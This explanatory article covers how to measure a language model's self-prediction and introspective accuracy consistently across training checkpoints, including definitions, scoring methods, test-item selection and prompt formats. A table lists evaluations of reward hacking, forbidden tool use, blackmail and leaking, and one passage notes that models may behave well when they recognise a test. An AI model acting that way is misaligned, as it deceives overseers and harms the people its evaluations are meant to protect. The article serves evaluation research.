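# Measuring a language model's introspective accuracy consistently across training checkpoints

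## What introspective accuracy is and why checkpoints are hard to compare

A language model's introspective accuracy is how well its statements about itself match what it does or what happens inside it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured one part of this in *Strangers to Themselves*. They gave models exam questions, objected when a model answered correctly, and recorded how often it gave up the right answer in each academic subject. They also asked the models to predict that rate. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, but its measured rate varied by subject.

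Suppose a developer trains such a model further to give way less often, then repeats both halves of the test. In this invented example, the model gives way in 40% of cases before the extra training and 5% afterwards, but predicts 0% both times. Its error shrinks from 40 percentage points to 5 because its behaviour has moved closer to its stock answer.

An object-level question, here the exam question followed by the objection, goes to the model directly, and the model's answer is the behaviour to be predicted. A hypothetical question asks the model what it would do, or what property its answer would have, if it were given the object-level question. The self-prediction score measures how well a model's answers to the hypothetical questions match its own measured behaviour.

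### Weights, checkpoints and activations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules that use them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue text but has not been specifically trained as an assistant. Post-training provides that training, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the training text consists of example requests with good answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to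 the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, comes up often in this subject because its developers publish checkpoints from every stage. But the labels can be misread. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* that the released base version of Olmo 3.1 32B had two more stages of training after the first pretraining stage, one on different data mixtures and another on long texts.

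A checkpoint's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to get from the text to a prediction, change from prompt to prompt. The model is a stack of blocks. Each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes from one block to the next, and each block adds its own contribution. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies OLMo 3 32B, whose residual stream holds 5,120 numbers per token and runs through 64 blocks. An experimenter can add a chosen set of numbers to the residual stream at a chosen block and then ask the model whether anything changed, or where. This is called an activation intervention, and it is useful because the experimenter knows the right answer.

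A self-report can therefore concern a disposition, such as a tendency to give way, or an event in the activations during a single prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one answer is represented in the forward pass (the single run through the blocks) that produces the answer. They suggest that no single forward pass represents a rate across many situations, so the model may have no representation of that rate to report. They offer this as an explanation for why training on self-description generalised so poorly in their experiments, but they did not test it directly.

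### Two definitions of introspection

For some purposes, a model's self-reports only need to match its observed behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) counts a model as successful whenever they match, whether the model consulted its own internals, picked up hints from the prompt or knew what chatbots tend to do. Strong models can fail even this standard. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both said that a short misleading insertion in the prompt would not change their answer. With the insertion, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten trials, and Gemini did so in all ten.

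However, agreement alone cannot distinguish self-knowledge from a good general theory of how chatbots behave. The two stricter definitions in use both try to make that distinction by comparing the model with an outsider.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow, logically or inductively, from one's training data. More exactly, a model M1 accesses a fact F by introspection if two conditions hold:

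1. M1 correctly reports F when asked.
2. A stronger model M2, which has M1's training data and receives the same question, does not report F.

By this standard, "I am GPT-4o" is unlikely to qualify as introspective even when true, because a developer has probably put it in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could qualify, unless the training data held many examples of negative feedback on such problems, because another model could then draw the same conclusion from that data.

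This last example shows a problem with comparing checkpoints. Because training adds data, the same true sentence may count as introspective at one checkpoint but not at the next, even though neither the model's wording nor its arithmetic has changed.

Giving one model all of another's training data is difficult, so Binder and colleagues instead fine-tune M2 on examples of M1's behaviour and assume that this is roughly equivalent. The measurement that suits their definition is therefore cross-prediction, in which one model predicts another's behaviour. The relevant figure is the self-specific advantage, which is the self-prediction score minus the score of an outside predictor with the same information. Their fine-tuned models showed this advantage on simple tasks.

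The second definition grew out of an argument about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) had proposed that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. On their account, a model that writes a sentence and infers from how wild it is that its temperature must be high has introspected, in a minimal sense.

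Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is far too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say whether he has a fever, and the fever did cause his report, but he has not introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose instead that a process counts as introspection if it gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider with no inside knowledge of the case could obtain with the same computation or less.

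They then tested whether four models from the GPT and Gemini families could report their own temperature. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, largely regardless of the actual setting. In a second experiment, other models read the prompt and the sentence and guessed the temperature of the model that had written it. The models that wrote the sentences did no better than the other models, and neither group beat chance.

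To apply this definition, an experimenter gives the outside predictor the same prompt and output as the model, allows it no more computation, and checks whether the model is still more accurate. For internal states, the outside predictor may be a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Song and colleagues would count it as introspection if a model read its temperature from its own internal configuration and an outsider needed a computationally intensive probe to do the same.

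Read strictly, the clause about compute is very demanding. An outsider who may run the model can ask it the object-level question and read the answer, which takes about as much compute as asking the hypothetical question. A model's prediction of its own single answer would then never count as privileged self-access. Song and colleagues do not apply the clause this strictly, and they cite the results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged self-access. Whether a result counts therefore depends heavily on what the outsider may do, and two checkpoints are comparable only if the outsider may do the same at both.

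Neither definition specifies how a model passes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeat Binder and colleagues' point that a model could succeed by self-simulation, computing internally the answer it would give and reading the property off that. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, but does not take this as proof that they are explicitly aware of their own processing. The mechanism matters for comparing checkpoints because, when a model's behaviour changes, self-simulation should automatically reflect the change, whereas a description the model learned earlier will immediately be out of date.

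### One set of weights, two moving parts

The same weights produce a language model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour, so a training step aimed at one can also change the other. By contrast, when a psychologist checks a person's self-description against a diary, the diary stays the same even if the person has learned to describe himself differently.

A little notation helps. Let S(r, b) be the score when predictions from checkpoint r meet the measured behaviour of checkpoint b. The change in self-prediction score between checkpoints 1 and 2 then splits in two:

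S(2,2) − S(1,1) = [S(2,2) − S(1,2)] + [S(1,2) − S(1,1)]

The first bracket holds the behaviour fixed at checkpoint 2 and replaces the old reports with the new ones. The second holds the reports fixed at checkpoint 1 and replaces the old behaviour with the new. In the invented case at the start, if the score is the error with a minus sign, S(1,1) is −40 while S(1,2) and S(2,2) are both −5. The whole gain of 35 points sits in the second bracket. An outside predictor that answered 0% for any AI system would have gained the same 35 points, so the self-specific advantage has not changed. (The split is not unique. One could also go by way of S(2,1), the new reports against the old behaviour, and the shares may come out differently.)

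If S(2,1) exceeds S(2,2), the new checkpoint describes its predecessor better than itself, so its self-description is stale. Blandfort and Pawar ran into this problem when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow self-predictions, but the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour being predicted, so the predictions could fit the earlier model instead of the current one.

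A model's self-reports sometimes follow changes in its behaviour without any training on self-description. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a small experiment that fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary prompts to give randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its response. The model then did better at questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which were not in the training data. The choice was limited to 50 words, and a simple association between prompt and label may explain the result.

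The opposite also happens. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), supervised fine-tuning taught a model to avoid certain ingredients. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while its explicit reporting of the constraint fell from 0.48 to 0.16 on a five-point scale. The failure was specific to listing the constraints on request. Another form of verbal self-report still beat a probe on the model's activations, so the lower score does not show that the model had lost all access to what it had learned.

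All of this assumes that the test stays the same across checkpoints, which is often not the case. Rubin and colleagues found that the same OLMo checkpoint located a perturbation in 37.7% or 89.6% of trials, depending on the block where they introduced it. A researcher who tuned that setting separately for each checkpoint could produce a spurious trend. The method of Binder and colleagues has a subtler problem. It requires fine-tuning the model to predict itself, which they note slightly alters its behaviour, so the model tested is no longer quite the checkpoint that came out of the training run.

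### What researchers have followed through training so far

The longest series of checkpoints come from studies of activation interventions. Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed one of two sentences and asked ten pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B which one it was. Accuracy rose above chance only late in pretraining. Rubin and colleagues ran a nine-sentence version on seven pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B and the released base model, and found that a probe could locate the perturbation long before the model could report it.

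*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the later stages of training. It injected concepts such as "bread" into the residual stream of four OLMo 3.1 32B checkpoints, from the base model to the end of reinforcement learning, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The DPO checkpoint was the first that could distinguish real injections from blank trials. This does not contradict the pretraining results, because detecting an injection is a different task from locating it. A claim about when introspection emerges in training therefore applies only to the task tested.

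Fewer studies examine statements about behaviour. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) follows self-reports through the checkpoints of Pythia, whose pretraining text predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, and through the training stages of an OLMo model whose pretraining text includes them. The comparison is relevant to where a model's talk about itself comes from. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answers would change if a cue were removed from the prompt. At every training batch, they compared its explanations with both its current and its original behaviour.

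A brief search found no study of self-prediction, with cross-prediction controls, at every checkpoint of one full training run. Guo and colleagues come closest, but they studied a fine-tuning run on narrow tasks, and the outside explainer they trained for comparison targeted the finished model.

Such a study could use the public OLMo and Pythia checkpoints. It would be expensive because each checkpoint needs its own behavioural measurements and, under Binder and colleagues' method, a copy fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour and at least one other model fine-tuned to predict that same behaviour. Early checkpoints pose a harder problem, because a model that cannot yet answer a question gives no evidence about its introspective accuracy. Fornasiere and colleagues report that at step 0 of pretraining, the model never answered "A" or "B".

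## Choosing what the model must predict and fixing the test items

A late checkpoint that gives the same answer to every test question provides as little evidence about self-knowledge as an early one that cannot answer any. The experimenter therefore has to choose the test items and what the model must predict about them before writing any hypothetical questions. The choice of prediction target alone can determine whether the same training run shows a large gain in introspective accuracy or none.

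### A property of the next answer

The simplest target is a property of one short answer. In an example from Binder and colleagues, the object-level task is to complete "Near the summits of Mount", and the hypothetical task is to predict the second character of that response. A model that would write "Fuji" should predict "u". In other items, the model predicts whether the next number it would give in a sequence is even or odd, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

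Asking a model to predict its whole answer would be too easy, because it could ignore the words "what would your output be", respond to the prompt that follows, and be right without having predicted anything. Asking for a property of the answer requires at least one further step.

The usual score is accuracy, the share of predictions that match the relevant property of the model's actual answer. The model answers the object-level question in a separate conversation at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. The baseline to beat is the score from always guessing the most common answer. If a checkpoint completes 60% of number sequences with an even number, always guessing "even" scores 60%. If a later checkpoint does so for 80% of sequences, the same guess scores 80%, so each checkpoint needs its own baseline.

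Accuracy at temperature 0 depends only on the model's top answer. Binder and colleagues also compare whole distributions. A model that names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should say "a" 70% of the time when asked for the second character of its answer. On sequences of animals, self-prediction training cut the average gap between predicted and measured distributions for Llama 3.1 70B from 23.0 to 8.7. Comparing distributions can detect a change between two checkpoints whose most probable answer is the same.

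Properties of long answers are a poor choice for the model to predict. Models did not beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model cannot simulate a long answer within a forward pass. They also concede that the tasks on which models succeeded have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know the second character of a response can run the prompt.

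### A rate over many situations

Developers more often want to know how a model tends to behave in situations they cannot easily test. Blandfort and Pawar therefore ask the model to predict rates. They divide each evaluation into conditions and measure a rate for each one. In the pushback test on exam questions, each academic subject is one condition. The model reads a description of the situation and estimates how many times out of 100 it would give up a correct answer.

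| Evaluation | Measured behaviour | One condition |
|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Difference in favourable decisions (loans, jobs, parole) between demographic groups | A decision topic and a group |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under mounting pressure | A task scenario |
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | An academic subject |
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer after pushback | An academic subject |
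| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | An academic subject |
| τ² policy | Making a booking change that airline policy forbids | A customer-service task |
| τ² transfer | Handing the customer to a human agent | A customer-service task |
| MASK | Asserting under pressure what the model denies when asked neutrally | A topic and a style of prompt |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | A scenario and a threat to the model's goal |

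The main score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is 1 when the two have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0 by convention. Blandfort and Pawar also record the average error and its direction, because correlation ignores the overall level. For example, predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate perfectly with measured rates of 50%, 60% and 70%, although each is 40 points too low. A checkpoint can therefore improve in correlation while its average error gets worse, or the reverse.

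The study covers twelve model entries: six small to mid-sized models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Averaged over models and evaluations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was +0.04 when the models saw only a description. It was +0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, and a question about AI agents in general gave an equally high correlation.

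Some of these rates suit a checkpoint comparison better than others. On Capability, the outcome depends on the answer key, so a model could correctly predict its own answer and still fail to predict whether that answer is right. On DiscrimEval, PropensityBench and the two τ² evaluations, the scored event is something the model does. But the last three involve long interactions that the model must forecast from the opening alone, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of the forecast.

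The pushback test's yield rate covers only questions that the model first answers correctly. If a later checkpoint answers more questions correctly, its rate includes harder questions and may rise even if the checkpoint is no more likely to yield on any given question. Experimenters can check for this by also reporting the rate on questions that every compared checkpoint answers correctly.

### The effect of a cue

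A third kind of target is whether one part of the prompt changes the answer. For example, a multiple-choice question might include the line "A professor thinks the answer is C". In the hypothetical question, the experimenter asks the model whether it would answer differently without that line. The experimenter then runs both versions, labels the item "changed" or "unchanged", and checks the prediction against the label. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain effects of this kind.

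Binder and colleagues tested a closely related target, whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. After training on its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, against a 50% baseline. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 76.5% of the time. Llama had led GPT-4o by about 17 points when predicting properties of its own short answers. Llama therefore appears to have privileged self-access to those properties, but not to whether its answer would change.

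The balance of labels will probably shift over a training run. If training makes a model more robust to hints, "unchanged" becomes the right answer almost every time. Averaging the accuracy on changed items with the accuracy on unchanged items prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, if enough changed items remain.

### Probabilities and uncertainty

The target can also be a quantity that the experimenter reads directly from the model's output probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. An invented example is "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". For sentences S₁ and S₂, the model's direct preference is

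ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. The self-report comes from a prompt such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. Its score is the log probability of the answer that favours S₁ minus that of the other answer, averaged over both orders of presentation so that a bias towards "1" cancels out. The correlation between the two preferences across pairs measures how well report and probability agree.

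The 21 open models in the study mostly chose the grammatical sentence, both when prompted for a judgement and when the choice was inferred from the probabilities they assigned. But the two sets of choices agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model's prompted judgements also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a very similar model.

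This target is practical for checkpoint work because the probabilities exist at every checkpoint and need no repeated sampling, even if the model would never write "1" or "2". But using them does not remove the effect of general skill. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when measured by direct probability, while larger ones did better when prompted. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that larger, newer models understand the prompts better. If understanding also improves during training, reports could come to match the probabilities without any improvement in self-access.

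The model's uncertainty about its answer is a related target. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compares a model's stated confidence with its uncertainty over the answer options in a separate pass, where it only answers the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two agreed better than chance after pretraining. Agreement improved after instruction tuning and again after task-specific fine-tuning.

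The study also trained the model on a game in which it either answers a question or delegates it, using only "answer" and "delegate" as labels. The gain carried over to the model's stated confidence. This shows transfer between two ways of expressing uncertainty about one question, a much smaller step than transfer from one question to a general rate. To call the improvement self-specific, one would also have to rule out that the model had learned more about which questions are hard in general.

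Activation interventions supply a different target, an internal fact that the experimenter has set.

### The tasks of Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* combines several targets in a benchmark called Introspect-Bench, which has 796 items in four tasks.

In each of the first task's 200 items, the model predicts the K-th word of its answer to an open-ended question. The score is the percentage of predictions that match exactly, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

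The second uses 196 ethical dilemmas with two options. One might set honesty against harm, between siblings, in a hospital, where one choice is irreversible. The model first reasons through the dilemma ten times, which gives an average probability p for each option. Separately, and without reasoning, it predicts the probabilities it would reach after reasoning (p′) and gives its immediate judgement (p\*). The scoring uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

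KL(p‖p′) = Σ p log(p/p′), compared with KL(p‖p\*).

If the first is smaller, the model has predicted more than the answer it would give without reasoning. For GPT-5.2 it was much smaller. This comparison is useful because it tests a reasoned answer without crediting the model for cases where reasoning changes nothing. It does not show that the prediction is about this model in particular, since another model might predict the effect of reasoning just as well.

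In the third task, the model sees a text it produced and picks, from a set of paraphrases, the prompt that led to it. In the fourth, called Heads-Up, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model tries to guess the word. Both tasks have 200 items, and the score is the percentage of correct choices or guesses.

Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score on word prediction (60.4%) and on the dilemmas (70.29%), but scored only 42.19% on identifying prompts, where Grok 4.1 Fast scored 60.69%. An average over the four tasks would hide such differences, so a checkpoint that improved on one task and got worse on another could appear unchanged.

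Anyone reusing the benchmark must also settle details on which the paper's main text and appendix differ. The main text gives K a range of 1 to 10, but the appendix lists only 1, 2 and 3. The main text describes five candidates, a question and four paraphrases, so chance is 20%. The prompt in the appendix offers only three, so chance is 33%. Hermes 4 405B scored 36.26% on this task, which is well above chance with five candidates but barely above it with three.

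### One training run, two opposite results

Blandfort and Pawar tested the effect of the prediction target. They fine-tuned four models on 30,000 questions about properties of single answers, following Binder and colleagues' method, then scored them on both single answers and rates. Llama-3.3-70B's single-answer accuracy on held-out categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

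| Model | Single-answer accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest answer | Correlation for self-reported rates | Correlation when shown the exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | +0.18 → +0.19 | +0.45 → +0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | +0.13 → +0.20 | +0.23 → +0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 | +0.20 → +0.14 |
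| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 | +0.40 → +0.33 |

The large single-answer gains may not come entirely from better self-prediction. Qwen initially scored below what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer, so part of its improvement may come from learning the answer format or which answers are frequent. The correlations are averages over few evaluations (only three each for Gemma and DeepSeek), so they could miss a small real improvement. Even so, a developer would report a marked rise in self-knowledge for all four models if they tracked single answers, but almost none if they tracked rates.

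Training on rates also produced narrow gains. It improved self-reported rates on some evaluations but did not consistently improve predictions the models made when shown the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar use the term "grain-locking" for this pattern, in which training at one level of abstraction improves self-prediction only at that level.

Their explanation is a hypothesis based on their idea that a forward pass represents a property of its own answer but not a rate. If so, fine-tuning for single answers only has to connect existing information to the report. For a rate, fine-tuning can at most teach the model to associate a type of question with a number, and that association would not extend to other types of question.

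They propose several tests. If the difficulty lies in combining many cases, a model that sees all the questions in a condition at once and estimates the overall rate should do worse than one that predicts each question separately and leaves the averaging to the experimenter. A more direct test would be to train a probe on an open model's activations to look for its behavioural rates. Finding them would count against the hypothesis, because the information would be present but unreported.

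Until someone runs these tests, neither target can substitute for the other. Claims about how a model will behave in deployment require rates, while claims about its access to its current computation require single answers or internal quantities. Tracking one target of each kind throughout training takes more work, but it shows whether a gain appears in only one of them.

### How much there is to know about one model

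A model can predict its own behaviour well simply because all models behave alike. If every model finds abstract algebra harder than geography, "I am worse at algebra" is true, but it says little about the model in question. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much room a target leaves for anything more specific:

knowable self-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation, across conditions, between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling, c, is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the sampling noise in the measured rates.

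Each measured rate is a true rate plus sampling error, which lowers every predictor's correlation by the same factor, c. Dividing by c corrects for this, so r_pool / c estimates the correlation between the other models' average and the true rates. The square of that ratio estimates the share of variation in the true rates that the average accounts for, and the rest could be specific to the model.

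On Capability, the other models' average correlated with a model's measured accuracy at +0.83. With an illustrative ceiling of 0.85, the ratio is 0.98 and its square is about 0.95, which leaves a share of about 0.05, close to the published 0.04. Almost everything one could know about the model's strong and weak subjects is common knowledge about models, so failure to find self-specific knowledge there means very little.

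The high case again uses illustrative values, with r_pool at 0.15 and c at 0.90. The ratio is 0.17, its square is 0.03 and the share is 0.97, which matches the highest value Blandfort and Pawar report for agentic policy tests. Here the other models' average is almost useless as a predictor, so a model with real self-knowledge could do much better.

That high figure is not very precise, however. The τ² policy test has only seven test conditions, on which the correlation with other models averaged −0.09, compared with +0.32 on the development conditions. With a ceiling of 0.90, a correlation of 0.32 gives a share of 0.87, which is still high but clearly different. Blandfort and Pawar use the shares only to rank their evaluations. On the test conditions, the shares were 0.76 for DiscrimEval, 0.69 for τ² transfer, 0.62 for PropensityBench and only about 0.10 for reward hacking.

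The share is also an upper limit, because some behaviour may be stable and peculiar to one model without the model being able to report it. The result depends on the comparison group, since a group of unusual models makes any model look distinctive.

The comparison group must stay the same throughout a training run, but the experimenter should recompute the share at every checkpoint because fine-tuning can make a model more typical. The group should exclude other checkpoints from the same run, since they have many of the same peculiarities and would make those peculiarities look like common behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar similarly exclude reasoning variants of the same base model.

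### Items that last the whole run

Refusal can stop being a useful prediction target as training continues. Suppose an early chat checkpoint refuses 20% of risky medical requests, 50% of requests about drugs and 80% of requests about weapons, which gives the model a pattern to predict. After more safety training, a later checkpoint refuses every request in the set. "I would refuse" is now always correct, but anyone would guess the same about a modern assistant. The correlation between predicted and measured refusal rates is also undefined, because the measured rates no longer vary.

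Blandfort and Pawar had the same problem with other harmful behaviours. In nine combinations of model and evaluation, the behaviour never occurred under any test condition. GPT-5.5, with or without reasoning, never used a forbidden tool in PropensityBench. They dropped all nine combinations and noted that some models may have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

Dropping cases protects each score but can distort a trend. If PropensityBench is dropped halfway through a run, the averages before and after that point cover different behaviours. For this reason, Blandfort and Pawar used only the four single-turn text evaluations when they compared small models with frontier models. A checkpoint series likewise needs a core of items that are usable at every checkpoint being compared. For refusal, that core would include borderline requests and harmless requests that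 resemble dangerous ones, because a well-trained model is more likely to keep refusing some of these and answering others.

To find such items, the experimenter can ask the object-level questions at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint and keep the conditions where behaviour varies at all three. If the late checkpoint does not exist yet, a finished model from an earlier run can be used instead. The final scoring needs fresh samples, since some of the variation in this pilot will have been due to chance.

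A useful set of test items needs answers that vary from item to item within each checkpoint, as well as answers that differ between models. *Me, Myself, and π* began with 750 generated dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly. This makes a shared stock answer less likely to succeed, but a particular checkpoint could still choose the first option in every dilemma.

For a series of checkpoints, selecting items on measured behaviour alone, as Blandfort and Pawar do, is safer, because a filter that also uses self-reports could favour the checkpoint whose reports helped to choose the items. Song, Mahowald and Hu kept items on which at least 5% of models disagreed, counting both direct probabilities and prompted judgements, which left 294 of 1,048 pairs. That is reasonable when comparing models on a common set.

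The weakest checkpoint limits how difficult the task can be. A model may be able to continue a sentence or a number sequence long before it can act as an airline agent. Even "What is the second character?" requires some knowledge of spelling, which can be checked by giving the checkpoint a word and asking for its second character. If it fails, its wrong self-predictions on that question do not show a lack of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues similarly suspect that GPT-3.5, whose self-prediction advantage was only 0.8 points, is too weak to work out its answer and then extract a property from it.

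Training data can also compromise the test set, because a model that has seen the items, or records of how models answer them, can recall instead of predicting. The test items should stay out of every training stage, including the prompts for reinforcement learning. Where the training text is public, the experimenter can search it for copies. Holding out whole categories of items adds further protection. Binder and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on six others, although they used the same properties for both. Blandfort and Pawar reserved all the cyber-security scenarios in PropensityBench for testing, along with the flight-change tasks in the τ² policy evaluation.

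Their results also show why researchers should not use the frozen test items to choose prompts or settings. On the development items, models seemed to predict their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, by 0.21 on PropensityBench and 0.17 on Capability. On the frozen test items, the differences were −0.11 and +0.03. A team that used the same items for development and testing would have reported self-knowledge on both evaluations when there was probably none.

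A model's behaviour can become easier or harder to predict during training even when the test items stay fixed. Binder and colleagues worried that self-prediction training might have made their models easier to predict, so they resampled the prompts until behaviour before and after training had similar entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread. The self-prediction results held. Over a long training run, resampling works best as a second analysis alongside the full fixed set, because it changes the mix of items.

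Finally, items can become too easy. In Heads-Up, every listed model scored between 91.02% and 99.18%, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. Before the run begins, the experimenter should build a reserve set with the same recipe and categories. For the dilemmas, the generator combines six moral conflicts with five relationships, five settings and five complications, and it can produce new dilemmas for the same combinations. When scores on the main set approach the maximum, the experimenter scores several checkpoints on both sets. Without that overlap, a drop on the new items could just mean that they are harder.

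## Asking for the self-prediction in the same way at every checkpoint

Suppose an experimenter asks three checkpoints from one training run what the second character of their response would be if they had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The base model may treat the question as part of a quiz and write more questions. An instruction-tuned checkpoint may answer "u". A later checkpoint, after safety training, may reply that a language model cannot predict its own responses. Only the instruction-tuned checkpoint has made a prediction, although all three might be equally able to make one.

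Even with the same prompt, a checkpoint's score also depends on whether it recognises a question, can follow the answer format and answers instead of refusing. An experimenter cannot remove these differences between checkpoints completely, but can choose a format that every checkpoint can handle, keep it fixed, and count how often each checkpoint gives no usable prediction.

### Scoring answer options or sampling text

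When the possible answers are fixed, the experimenter can read the prediction from the model's next-token probabilities instead of having the model write an answer. If the options are "even" and "odd", the prediction is whichever word the model gives the higher probability. This works for base models and for models that would refuse to write an answer.

Suppose an early checkpoint gives "even" a probability of 0.3% and "odd" 0.1%, and a later one gives them 72% and 24%. Both checkpoints give "even" three times the probability of "odd", so they make the same prediction with the same relative confidence. But the total probability on the two options has risen from 0.4% to 96%, because the later checkpoint has learned to answer in this format. The experimenter should record that total alongside the prediction.

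A model may also favour one word, or the option that comes first, regardless of the question. Averaging over both orders of the options cancels a preference for position. A preference for a word shows up when we compare how often a checkpoint predicts each word with how often that answer is correct.

Sampled text shows what a user would see, which can differ from the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. A checkpoint whose sampled text is a refusal may still give "odd" more probability than "even". Sampling is also the only choice when a provider does not reveal probabilities. For a series that starts with a base model, option probabilities are the better main score, and sampled text can be a second score starting at the first checkpoint that can answer questions.

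### Worked examples in the prompt

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A few-shot prompt puts several answered examples before the question, which helps a base model produce the right kind of text. However, examples taken from the model's own behaviour also give it information about the answer.

When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates under other conditions, the average correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. In a related test, six models predicted about equally well from their own records (0.24) and from one another's (0.25). The gain therefore came from information in the records that any reader could have used.

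Using records of each checkpoint's own behaviour as examples would also change the prompt every time, and records from the first checkpoint would go out of date. Examples that show only the form of the answer avoid both problems. One prompt from Binder and colleagues tells the model that if its response had been "abc", it should reply "b". An experimenter can write a few examples of this kind, balance the answers between the options, and use them in the same order at every checkpoint.

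### Chat template and wording

A chat template adds markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Post-trained checkpoints have learned what these markers mean, but base models usually have not. Plain text avoids this problem, but a chat model may behave differently without its template. The word "you" is also ambiguous for a base model, because it could refer to an AI assistant or to a student taking an exam.

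No single format suits every checkpoint, so the best solution is to score all checkpoints in plain text and also score the post-trained ones in the chat template. The plain-text scores cover the whole run, and comparing the two formats on the post-trained checkpoints shows how much the template changes the result. The object-level question must use the same format as the hypothetical question. Otherwise, a model could correctly predict what it would say in a chat, but the experimenter would check that prediction against a plain-text continuation.

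The experimenter should also choose the prompt's wording before seeing any scores. Blandfort and Pawar tested two versions of their self-report prompt, and one asked the model to say how it would actually act, not what the user might want to hear. Choosing the better version for each model and evaluation after seeing the results would have raised the correlation by 0.07 on average, and by 0.28 in one case. Rewriting the prompt for each new checkpoint could therefore produce a false trend.

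### Reasoning on or off

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A model asked to predict the second character of its response can use this reasoning to write the whole response and read off the character. Binder and colleagues do not allow this, because they hypothesise that basic introspective abilities do not depend on written reasoning.

Blandfort and Pawar propose telling a model to write its answer first and then convert it into a prediction. If this improved its predictions, it would suggest that the model can simulate itself but does not do so unprompted.

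If a series starts with a base model, all checkpoints can share the same setting only with reasoning off. If later checkpoints will reason in normal use, the experimenter can add a second series with reasoning on. Blandfort and Pawar treat one model's two settings as separate systems, because reasoning changes the model's behaviour as well as its self-prediction.

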